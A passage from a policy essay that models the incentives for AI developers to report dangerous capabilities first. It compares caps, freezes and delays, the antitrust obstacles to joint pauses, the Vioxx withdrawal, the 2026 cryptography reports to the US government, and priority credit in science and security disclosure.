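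Offering a prize for the second report raises the prize needed to induce the first. If a developer that stayed silent could still collect r by reporting second, the condition becomes R ≥ (1 − q)c + qr. With q at 0.8, a second prize of 10 raises the necessary first prize from 20 to 28.

The result reverses when the restriction falls only on the developer that reported. Let k be the reporter's loss from this restriction, and g a developer's gain when a rival has to stop, for example from winning the rival's customers. A developer that reports gets R − k, while one that stays silent can expect qg, because with probability q the rival reports and is restricted instead. Reporting is then worthwhile only if R ≥ k + qg.

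Suppose k is 100 and g is 50. The reward must reach 110 when q is 0.2 and 140 when q is 0.8, so a developer now has more reason to wait when a rival is likely to report. In practice, k would probably also be larger than c, because a developer that stops alone loses ground to its rivals as well as revenue.

The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act are closer to this second situation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Each order must name the developer and the models it covers. The order also binds the developer's affiliates and successors and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not an independent rival with an equally dangerous model. The Secretary could issue a separate order against the rival, but would need grounds for it.

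A capability finding could help justify an order even though it is not a reportable incident. The developer would have no duty to report the finding promptly, and if it did so anyway, the Secretary could stop its model and leave its rivals' models running. The order is discretionary, so the developer would not be certain to lose by reporting, but this part of the bill still gives it a reason to stay silent.

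### Why everyone might report, or nobody

The chance q depends partly on what developers expect of each other. Suppose two developers have made the same finding and face a symmetric restriction costing each of them 100. The first to report gets 40, and if both report at once, each has an even chance of being counted as first.

If each developer expects the other to report, both will report. Each then has an expected gain of 20 from the reward and a loss of 100, for a net loss of 80, whereas a developer that stayed silent would lose the full 100. If each expects the other to stay silent, both will stay silent, because they lose nothing by doing so and a developer that reported alone would lose 60. Both outcomes are stable, because neither developer gains by changing only its own choice.

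Both developers prefer that neither reports, and they can reach that outcome without an agreement if each notices that nobody ever reports. In this example, a developer should report only if it thinks the other is at least 75% likely to report. This threshold is higher than the 60% given by the simple condition above because a developer that reports may still miss the reward if the other reports first.

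A reward of 80 lowers the tipping point to one in three. Above 100, silence is no longer stable, because a developer does better by reporting even if the other is certain to keep quiet. A smaller reward may have no effect for years and then work quickly after one company reports and the others revise their expectations.

### How closely do developers reach the same capabilities?

A rival can report only what it has found, so q is roughly the chance that a rival has made the same finding multiplied by the chance that it would then report it. In a cartel, the chance that a rival has the same finding is close to 100%. If that chance is 50% among AI developers, and a rival with the finding would report it 60% of the time, q is 30% and the reward must cover 70% of the cost of the restriction.

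Having several rivals raises q. If four rivals each had an independent 30% chance of making the finding and reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 76%. This is probably too high, because developers train similar models on similar hardware and often run similar tests, so they are likely to succeed or fail together.

There is some evidence that developers could independently reach the same finding at about the same time, which is called parallel discovery. For example, Amodei has said that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, although a race that close also makes Anthropic's delay look like a larger sacrifice.

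Two announcements in 2025 suggest that two leading developers can reach a similar level of concern within a couple of months. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Eight weeks later, in July, OpenAI decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Both companies acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence, and they used different thresholds. OpenAI also had time to read Anthropic's announcement, which may have made it easier to take a similar step. One pair of public announcements is little evidence of how often developers reach similar concerns so close together, or of what they find and keep to themselves.

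Closeness in general ability is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a rival with an equally capable model may never run the test that would reveal the danger. But training a model to a given level tends to get cheaper, so other developers will probably reach most capabilities eventually. Therefore q depends heavily on the period in question, and may be low for the next month but high for the next two years.

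### A developer nine months ahead

If a developer finds a dangerous capability nine months before any rival is likely to, and the chance of a rival reporting it in that time is 5%, the developer has almost no reason to race. To get a report, the authority would have to offer a reward that covers 95% of the cost of the restriction.

The restriction may also affect developers unequally, even if the same rule covers all of them. If it applies to any model with the capability, and only one developer has such a model, only that developer has to stop. Its rivals can use the time to catch up.

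Even a generous reward may not bring a prompt report. Suppose the reward is 100, each month without the restriction is worth 5 to the developer, and the chance of a rival reporting first is 2% a month. Waiting another month gains the developer about 5, against an expected loss of 2 from the reward. The developer does best to wait until the monthly chance rises to about 5%, and then report just before its rivals are ready. It would still be first, but others would have lost most of the nine months they could have used to prepare.

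An authority could require prompt reporting, as American leniency does, and use dated test records to check when the developer learned of the capability. But it would still have to offer enough to make the developer report at all. A verifier or whistleblower would probably be more effective here than a reward for being first, because neither depends on a rival catching up.

### Two developers level with each other

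Two equally advanced developers are the best candidates for something like leniency. Each can reasonably suspect that the other has the same result, and under a symmetric restriction, staying silent protects neither if the other reports. If each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will report, the simple condition requires a reward of only 20% of the cost of the restriction.

If both developers believe that developers in general keep such things quiet, q may be 10%, and the reward has to reach 90%, even though their technical position is the same in both situations. An authority would therefore have to persuade developers that others will report. Antitrust authorities do this by pointing to rivals who have already confessed, but this authority couldn't do the same until somebody had reported.

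The authority would also need a clear way to decide who came first. If two companies run similar tests in the same week, a few hours could determine who gets the reward. Markers like those in antitrust could settle the order, but much would still depend on luck.

### A trailing developer tests a rival's public model

In the last case, a developer that is behind has no dangerous model of its own but finds the capability when it tests a rival's public model. Its report would be closer to a complaint than a confession. Antitrust leniency does not cover such complaints, since a customer that complains about a cartel has no fine to waive.

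The restriction may not hurt the trailing developer, and may even help it by holding back the leader. If the trailing developer stands to gain 20, then c is −20 and it benefits from reporting even without a reward. The report could still be valuable, particularly because the public already has access to the model. But paying for it would waste money and give developers an extra reason to search for problems in each other's products.

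The possibility of such a report does put pressure on the leader. Anyone who can use a public model can test it, so the company that released it should expect others to find what it found. If this raises q from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward the leader needs falls from 80 to 40. An authority could use this pressure by acting on reports about anyone's model while rewarding developers only for reports about their own. But the pressure begins when the model is released, and a developer worried about outside testers can keep a dangerous model for internal use, where rivals cannot test it.

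## Does restricting every rival equally leave the reporter no worse off?

A symmetric restriction applies to every developer on the same terms, but that could mean at least three different rules. A developer that is ahead would lose its lead under one and keep it under the other two.

### A cap, a freeze and a delay

In an example with invented numbers, developer A is six months ahead of developer B, and both work at the same speed. In month 0, A finds and reports that its newest model has reached a dangerous level of capability, which B would reach in month 6. The authority responds with a six-month restriction.

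One possible rule is a cap at the reported level, so that nobody may build a more capable model than A's. A has to stop advancing. B is below the cap, so it carries on as before and reaches A's level in month 6, just as the cap ends. A has then lost its whole lead, even though the cap applied equally to both.

The authority could instead freeze all frontier training, whatever level a developer has reached. B then stays six months behind and reaches the level in month 12.

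Under an equal delay, each developer waits six months after reaching the capability level. A reaches it in month 0 and waits until month 6. B catches up in month 6 and waits until month 12, when A is six months ahead again.

But B may not have to wait that long. If A spends its six months building safeguards and the authority passes them on, B might need only two months to install and test them, which would cut A's lead from six months to two.

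| Rule | A moves past the level | B reaches the level | B moves past the level | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| Six-month cap | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |
| Six-month freeze | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Six-month delay for each developer | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Six-month delay for A, two months for B | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 8 | 2 months |

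If A leads by L months and a cap lasts D months, A keeps L − D months of its lead, or none if D is larger than L. Under the delay rule, if A's safeguards save B a total of s months, A keeps L − s months.

The reward A would need depends heavily on the choice of rule. Suppose that standing still for six months costs A 30 in revenue and that each month of lead is worth 10. A then loses 90 under the cap, 70 under the shortened delay, and 30 under the freeze or the full delay. If A thinks there is a 20% chance that someone else will report, the reporting condition from the previous section requires a reward of 72 under the cap but only 24 under the freeze.

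Sharing safeguards is good for the public, even though it shortens B's delay. Making B repeat four months of work only to keep the race fair would waste time its staff could spend on other risks. But A pays for the work and loses ground by sharing it, so it has a reason to keep its safeguards to itself. The authority could make B wait the full six months anyway, or make B pay A for the safeguards it uses.

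### What a leader and a follower would want

A would probably like the freeze best. The full delay gives A the same lead in the end, but B catches up first, and A then has to trust the authority to make B wait. By month 6 the authority may have new officials, and B's customers may be asking for the new model.

B would like the cap best, since it loses nothing and gains six months. It would like the delay second best, since it could keep working for now and its delay may be shorter than A's. The freeze is worst for B, which would have to stop even though its model is not yet dangerous.

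This is a problem for the authority, because the leader is usually the first to have something to report. A cap is also the easiest of the three rules to justify on safety grounds. It stops development exactly where somebody has found a danger, whereas a freeze also stops developers well short of that point. The authority may therefore have to choose between a rule that is easy to defend and one that makes the leader willing to report.

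A leading developer that asks for a freeze also invites suspicion. When Anthropic called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. That accusation could be stronger against a freeze, which would preserve the developers' current ranking while it lasted.

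*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, includes versions of all three rules. The group would start with a freeze, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. A later option is an equal delay, which would let companies use a model for AI research only once at least nine months had passed since it finished training. The group also mentions a cap, under which no model above a fixed capability threshold could help with AI research.

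These proposals are meant to slow AI progress generally, and a developer's report would not trigger them, but they show that a freeze may stop less progress than it appears to. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could spend a pause generating data for later training, and that human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. A would have the better model for generating data, but B could study whatever A had already released, so a six-month lead might grow or shrink during a freeze.

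### Anthropic's offer to stop if others do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. The company wrote that it expects it would accept something like a freeze, by slowing down or temporarily pausing, if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Anthropic wrote that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to check that the others had stopped. Checking is hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead. Somebody would also have to decide what starts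 and ends the pause.

The offer is weak evidence that developers fear falling behind more than they fear stopping, because no verification system existed and Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer. According to Outlook Business, the AI researcher Gary Marcus argued that Anthropic did not really want a pause and was drawing attention to an option it didn't plan to take, ahead of selling its shares to the public.

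Since then Anthropic has accepted a small restriction without waiting for its rivals. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. He said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

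If every developer adopted this rule, all would be delayed equally and the order of the race would not change. Anthropic is adopting it alone, so it falls a little further behind with each new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the promise is hopelessly inadequate, and supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough for self-improvement to run its course. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

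Anthropic can keep using its older models for research during each wait, so it probably loses much less than the full 84 days, which would be a serious handicap in a race where the leaders are a few months apart. The gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 gives some idea of how much delay a company thinks it can accept when its rivals have not agreed to any.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman prefer a different kind of limit. In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, they proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, Lotz reports. This is closer to a cap, though one that would change over time. The companies might therefore disagree about what equal treatment means if they tried to negotiate it.

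### Equal rules and unequal revenues

Even a freeze that preserves every developer's place can hurt some of them much more than others. If it stops only training, developers can keep selling the models they already have. In June the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) made this point about Anthropic's offer, calling a pause by competitors "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in.

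Suppose developer A earns 100 a month from existing models, developer B earns 20, and each spends 50 a month on staff and computers. During a six-month freeze on training, A makes a profit of 300 and B loses 180. B must find investors willing to cover the loss while it has nothing new to show them. It might go out of business even though both developers stopped training for the same length of time.

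The outcome changes if the authority also takes existing models off the market, as it might if they had the dangerous capability too. Both companies would then lose 300, but A would give up 600 in revenue and B only 120. A developer with many customers therefore has good reason to find out, before it reports, whether the restriction will cover training or sales.

Rules about computing power can have similar effects. The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a pause by requiring companies to use their computers only to run existing models for outside customers, and to leave the rest idle. A company with plenty of customers would hardly be affected, but one that had built a data centre mainly for training would be paying for idle machines.

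The group's longer-term option would reserve perhaps 70% of each company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A company with ten times as many computers as a rival would still have ten times as much computing power for research. But the companies would have to publish most of their safety work, which would help any developer that wanted to use a rival's safeguards.

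An authority could try to even out these losses by paying the companies that lose the most. It would need to know how much each company would have earned without the restriction, and every company would have a reason to overstate the amount.

### Foreign developers and open-weight models

An American order can bind American companies while leaving their foreign rivals free, which is the most common objection to restricting AI in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that a regulatory agency for AI would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints".

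How much a freeze would help Chinese developers depends on how they have been making progress. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. If Chinese developers could keep up their present pace without American help, a six-month freeze might erase that lead. But the group thinks they owe much of their progress to training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in America. It estimates they would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. On that estimate, a six-month freeze would erase roughly half of the lead.

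The estimate is the group's own judgement, and it describes a country's lead rather than one company's. A reporter whose closest rivals are all American could keep its position at home during a freeze. Equal US restrictions offer much less protection to a reporter that competes mainly with Chinese companies for customers in Asia.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) tries to deal with both kinds of rival. Under his plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators and then coordinate with other companies in democratic countries. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He calls the evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. They could tell A whether B had stopped, provided B had let them in. In his November essay, Amodei also wrote that stopping AI development altogether would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because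 authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create another gap in an equal restriction. An authority can forbid developers to release new ones but cannot recall the copies people already have. If B released such a model a month before A's report, people could keep using it through hosting companies or on their own machines while A's comparable model was off the market. B might lose very little, particularly if it had never charged for the model.

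A delay could work if it applied before release, while the developer still has the only copy. A cap would be less reassuring, because if a developer released an open-weight model just under the permitted level, other people could train it further, including people in countries where the cap didn't apply.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to pause

If equal restrictions reduce what a developer loses by reporting, developers might try to agree on them without waiting for a government, but this could be illegal in the United States. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Sherman Act, the same statute under which prosecutors offer leniency to cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade.

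Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But some are illegal "per se", meaning a court condemns them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output normally fall into this group. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it as an agreement to limit output.

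The danger depends on how the companies organise the pause. Felstead works through several versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme:

- If each developer decides for itself to pause, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- If developers sign a contract to pause together, they risk per se treatment.
- If each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still reduces another company's output, much as a direct agreement would.

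Anything the companies do to make a pause more reliable also increases their legal risk. Promises to notify each other, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating all help keep a pause in place, but in court they would help a claimant prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

Companies might not be able to defend themselves by appealing to safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers. But a company's lawyers would have to consider that finding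 out could take years of litigation and end in treble damages. Federal officials could not remove this risk by promising not to sue, because state attorneys general can sue too.

The antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop when their models crossed a specified capability threshold, because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. More modestly, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could explain when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. The agencies have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions have asked them to protect safety work by AI companies.

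Amodei seems to agree. He wrote in September that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". For a first-to-report reward, the restriction on rivals should therefore come from a statute. If a law made one developer's report trigger an order to the whole industry, the companies would not have to make any agreement with each other.

### The withdrawal of Vioxx

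A statutory order may still reach rivals too late. In the pharmaceutical industry, for example, one company took its product off the market months before regulators acted on similar products.

Merck's painkiller Vioxx, used mainly for arthritis, brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003. On 30 September 2004 the company withdrew the drug worldwide, after a trial with about 2,600 patients showed that people who took it for more than 18 months had more heart attacks and strokes than people who took a placebo. Merck's shares fell about 27% that day.

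Vioxx belonged to a class of drugs called COX-2 inhibitors. Pfizer sold two others, Celebrex and Bextra, which initially stayed on the market. On 17 December Pfizer disclosed that a trial had linked Celebrex to heart problems as well. On 7 April 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, partly because it could also cause severe skin reactions. The agency asked the makers of Celebrex and related older prescription painkillers to add its most serious warning to their labels.

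Just over six months passed between Merck's withdrawal and the warnings for the whole class. For the first eleven weeks, Pfizer could hope to win Merck's former patients. Even afterwards, the two companies were in different positions, since Pfizer kept selling Celebrex with a warning and Merck never brought Vioxx back.

The comparison is limited because Merck may not have reported promptly. Patients who sued argued that it had known about the danger for years, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims. Some of the drugs may also have been more dangerous than others, which would have made it reasonable to treat them differently. Regulators needed time to find out whether this was so.

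An authority for AI would face the same delay if it tested each rival's model before restricting it. In the earlier example, suppose that a freeze stops A immediately, stops B only after a lag, and ends for both on the same day. A then loses a month of its lead for every month of lag, so a six-month lag makes the freeze as bad for A as the cap.

The authority could avoid this by stopping similar models first and testing them afterwards, as in the coordinated pausing scheme. Some developers would then lose weeks of work over models that turned out to be harmless. This may be acceptable if the tests take ten days, but probably not if they take six months.

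### The cryptography reports of 2026

In late 2026 two American developers reported the same kind of dangerous finding to the government, concerning cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transactions and private messages secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, and that the public faced no immediate threat from them. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

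VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that Google had also reported progress, though to a lesser extent. He writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. They had been talking privately with the government since the summer.

What the government asked for in return is disputed. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026), who relays this account in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed it. VandeHei also reported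 that the administration had asked the companies to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the agency disputed the reports on 8 December.

If the reports are right, the request was much narrower than a freeze on frontier training, but it did not apply equally to every rival. It went only to companies that had told the government what they had found. A developer that had made the same discovery and kept quiet would not have received it, and nor would a university or a laboratory abroad.

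Treating everyone equally would have been difficult here. The agency would have had to ask every AI developer, and perhaps every academic cryptographer, to stop working on certain mathematical problems. The request would have revealed to all of them where to look. For some capabilities, the authority may have to choose between restricting rivals and keeping the finding secret.

A request also gives companies less legal protection than an order. OpenAI and Anthropic made no agreement if each decided alone to comply, but if they had agreed with each other to pause, encouragement from officials might not have protected them from antitrust liability. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that tacit approval by government employees gave oil companies no immunity for fixing prices.

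Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, objected to slowing the research at all. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she supports closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of anything that threatens systems in use. But she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories. If adversaries are going to find the same weaknesses, a pause mostly delays defenders. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more cryptography.

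One of the officials' fears, VandeHei writes, was that China could steal the American work and use it to make progress of its own. If so, continuing the research might help adversaries more than pausing it. Which argument is stronger depends on whether adversaries would make the same progress sooner by theft or by their own efforts, and neither Goldwasser nor the government has published evidence on that. The companies cited Goldwasser's argument in their joint statement, adding that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, which addresses the fear of theft without stopping research.

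The two discoveries are better evidence of parallel discovery than the biological safeguards of 2025, because the companies say they found the weaknesses separately. They do not say how far apart the discoveries were, and they are withholding the exact dates. The government may know which company reported first. If it had promised a reward for reporting first, the other company would have had to trust the government about who won.

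Secrecy also makes equal treatment hard to check. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without saying so publicly, and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. A developer deciding whether to report a finding to such a regime would have to rely on a promise of equal treatment, because it might learn what it must stop doing itself but have no way to confirm that its rivals received the same instructions.

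## Would public credit for being first be reward enough?

An authority that cannot guarantee equal restrictions could still publicly credit the first developer to report a dangerous capability, at almost no expense, much as a textbook names the first person to make a discovery. Scientists compete hard for this kind of credit, but they have more to gain from it than a company does and less to lose by publishing.

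### Priority as payment

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton described recognition as the only property right a scientist keeps in a discovery. Anyone may use a published result without paying, so its discoverer owns only the credit for finding it. That credit, known as priority, normally goes to whoever publishes first.

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David later analysed priority as a form of payment. According to AcaWiki's summary of their 1994 article, *Toward a new economics of science*, one of their starting points was that scientific work is very costly for outsiders to monitor. *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996) builds on that article. If a university paid for effort, a lazy scientist could claim to have worked hard and failed. Other scientists can check a published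 result, so payment has to depend on results.

Rewarding the runner-up is risky because anyone could copy the winner's result and claim to have reached it independently. Most of the reward therefore goes to the first scientist, who must make the discovery public to claim it. Universities also pay scientists a salary, usually for teaching, because those who weren't first would otherwise have no income.

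An authority has a similar problem with AI developers, since it cannot see their internal tests. But Barba Navaretti and colleagues contrast scientists with companies, which profit from knowledge that their rivals lack. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in late December 1947 and kept it secret for about seven months while it worked on patents, although the inventors also wanted to publish and establish their priority. By one estimate, perhaps 25 organisations could have made a transistor once they knew it was possible. Patents gave Bell some protection when it published, but a developer has no comparable protection when it reveals that its model can help build a weapon.

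### What second place costs a scientist

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much credit scientists lose when another team beats them to a result. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing, structural biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that usually keeps new deposits hidden for two to six months. If two teams deposit the same structure during that period, neither can have copied the other.

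Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The losing teams' papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners' and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Winners received about 56% of the citations and losers about 44%, so second place still earned a lot of credit. Papers that came out within a month of each other were cited equally. Those that came out eight months behind received about 50% fewer citations, though teams that took longer may have differed in other ways.

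Scientists expected losing a race to be much worse than it was. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent thought that the loser would get 59% fewer citations and that the chance of losing a race between submission and publication was 27%. The actual chance was about 3%, or 8% for projects most like the one in the survey. Ryan Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not". Credit can therefore motivate people strongly even when being first makes only a moderate difference.

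Public credit might motivate a small developer less than a well-known one. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, the well-known laboratory got 65% of the citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%. An authority could officially name a small developer as the first reporter, which nobody has the power to do in science, but it could not make journalists or customers pay attention.

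Suppose a restriction costs every developer 100, public credit is worth 50 in total, and there is an 80% chance that a rival will report. If the first reporter gets all the credit, a developer loses 50 by reporting and an expected 80 by staying silent, so it does better to report. If the credit is split 56 to 44, the first reporter gets 28 and the second gets 22. A developer then loses 72 by reporting first, but an expected 62 or so by waiting and reporting second if the rival reports. It now does better to wait, even though the total credit is the same.

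### Racing and quality

Competition for credit can also make scientists careless. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the archive's objective measures of quality, such as how fine a level of detail the experiment captured. They predicted how many citations each structure would attract from what scientists knew about the protein beforehand. Scientists finished the most promising structures more than two months faster than the least promising ones, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. (The comparison is between the 90th and 10th percentiles.)

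Important proteins may simply be harder to study. Hill and Stein therefore compared these scientists with federally funded groups whose job is to fill gaps in the archive and who publish only about 20% of their structures in journals. Those groups also produced lower-quality structures for more important proteins, but the decline was less steep. The difference suggests that competition lowered the quality of the most promising structures by about 0.4 standard deviations.

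In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a competitor was unlikely and others that one was very likely. The first group planned to take 17 months to finish. The second planned to take 11, with slightly fewer quality checks. Researchers in most other fields surveyed responded similarly.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

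A developer competing for credit might likewise skip repeating a test or checking whether its result was a fluke. This may be acceptable for the sake of an early warning, since an outside team can usually rerun a test on an AI model more easily than a biologist can grow a new protein crystal. But unlike a careless paper about a protein, a careless capability report could trigger a restriction on the whole industry.

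### Credit for finding security flaws

Software security also rewards people for being first, and the flaws they find are often dangerous. When a researcher reports a flaw, the software's maker normally thanks them by name in an advisory, the public notice that describes the flaw and how to fix it. Many companies also pay a bounty, but usually only for the first report of a flaw. The researcher and the company often agree on a disclosure date so that users can install a fix before attackers learn the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days.

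For years, many companies offered only credit to people who reported security flaws. Microsoft began paying bounties only in 2013, although researchers had been sending it reports for well over a decade. In 2009 three of the best finders, Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov, announced that they would stop reporting flaws for free, under the slogan "No more free bugs".

A US government working group surveyed security researchers in 2016 and found that only 15% expected a bounty for disclosing a flaw, while 70% expected regular communication about it. Many researchers are evidently willing to report flaws without payment, but credit may not be their reason. Some enjoy the work, and others already earn a salary for it. People who sell flaws to criminals or spies are also unlikely to fill in such a survey.

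### When the danger is in the company's own model

A security advisory makes the researcher who found the flaw look good and the software's maker look bad. An AI developer that reported its own model would be both the researcher and the maker, so customers who saw it credited would also learn that its product was dangerous.

Investors may not care who found the problem. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, found that a software company lost about 0.6% of its market value on average when somebody announced a flaw in its product. The loss was no smaller when the company had found the flaw itself. It was larger when the company had no fix ready, which suggests that a developer would do better to receive credit after putting safeguards in place.

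Some capability findings could be good publicity. A model that can break into a bank's network can probably help the bank defend it, so customers may see the report as proof of skill. A finding about biological weapons has much less commercial appeal.

Secret findings are harder to reward with public credit. In the early 1970s James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the work secret. American researchers made the same discoveries independently a few years later, published them and became famous. GCHQ revealed the earlier work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

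Credit that may arrive more than twenty years late is a weak reason to report something now. The cryptography reports of 2026 became public much sooner, but without exact dates the public cannot tell which company was first.

### Do recruits, customers and investors respond?

Credit can help a scientist get a better job, but it benefits a company only if it changes how other people act. Amodei claims that responsible practices attract recruits, as part of a theory he calls the "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's practices to compete. He considers these effects "very strong" and says they help the leading company most but still help others to some extent. He also accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom.

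Amodei bases this claim on his own experience of recruiting, and when making it he does not name any practice that attracted recruits or any company that copied one. He also has a stake in the theory, because it helps justify Anthropic's decision to build powerful AI.

The history of company safety policies is a partial test of Amodei's theory. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied safeguards to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy the following May. This sequence fits Amodei's theory. But the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and governments sought further commitments at a second summit in May 2024. The sequence therefore does not show whether the companies were responding to recruits,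 to governments or to each other.

There is better evidence that researchers value recognition for themselves. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that companies that let their scientists publish tended to offer lower pay. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) describes the resulting conflict between scientists who want to publish and employers who worry about competitors. An authority could use this conflict by naming the employees who made a capability finding as well as the company. Those employees would then have a personal reason to argue for reporting it, although they might not be the ones who decide.

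None of this evidence measures what a company would gain from being first to report a dangerous capability. Credit might persuade a developer that was already close to reporting, particularly if it was competing for researchers who care about safety. Credit seems very unlikely to make up for a pause that costs billions of dollars.

### A sealed report

An authority can still make credit more useful by letting a developer earn it before the public hears about it. Scientists have done this for centuries. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and revealed the solution two years later. If somebody else had announced the law in the meantime, Hooke could have proved he already knew it.

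A modern version could work like this:

1. The developer sends its full report to the authority, which records the time.
2. The authority publishes a hash of the report, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the text. The hash does not reveal the text, but changing even one word of the report would produce a different hash.
3. Outside testers check the finding while the developer and the government deal with the danger.
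4. On an agreed date, or once safeguards are in place, the authority publishes the report and names the developer. Anyone can then check the report against the hash.

The authority needs the full report at the first step because a hash, like Hooke's anagram, doesn't reveal the danger. The authority should also keep a record of every sealed report and eventually say whether each one proved correct. Otherwise a developer could file twenty guesses and publicise only the one that was right.

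Rivals can tell from even an unreadable hash that somebody has found something. The authority could hide the hash among routine filings, for example by publishing a hash of every risk summary that developers submit, whether or not it contains a capability finding. Some reports may also be too dangerous to publish in full. The authority could then release only the developer's name, the date and the general type of danger, but outsiders would have less to check and the credit would probably be worth less.

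### Shared and confirmed credit

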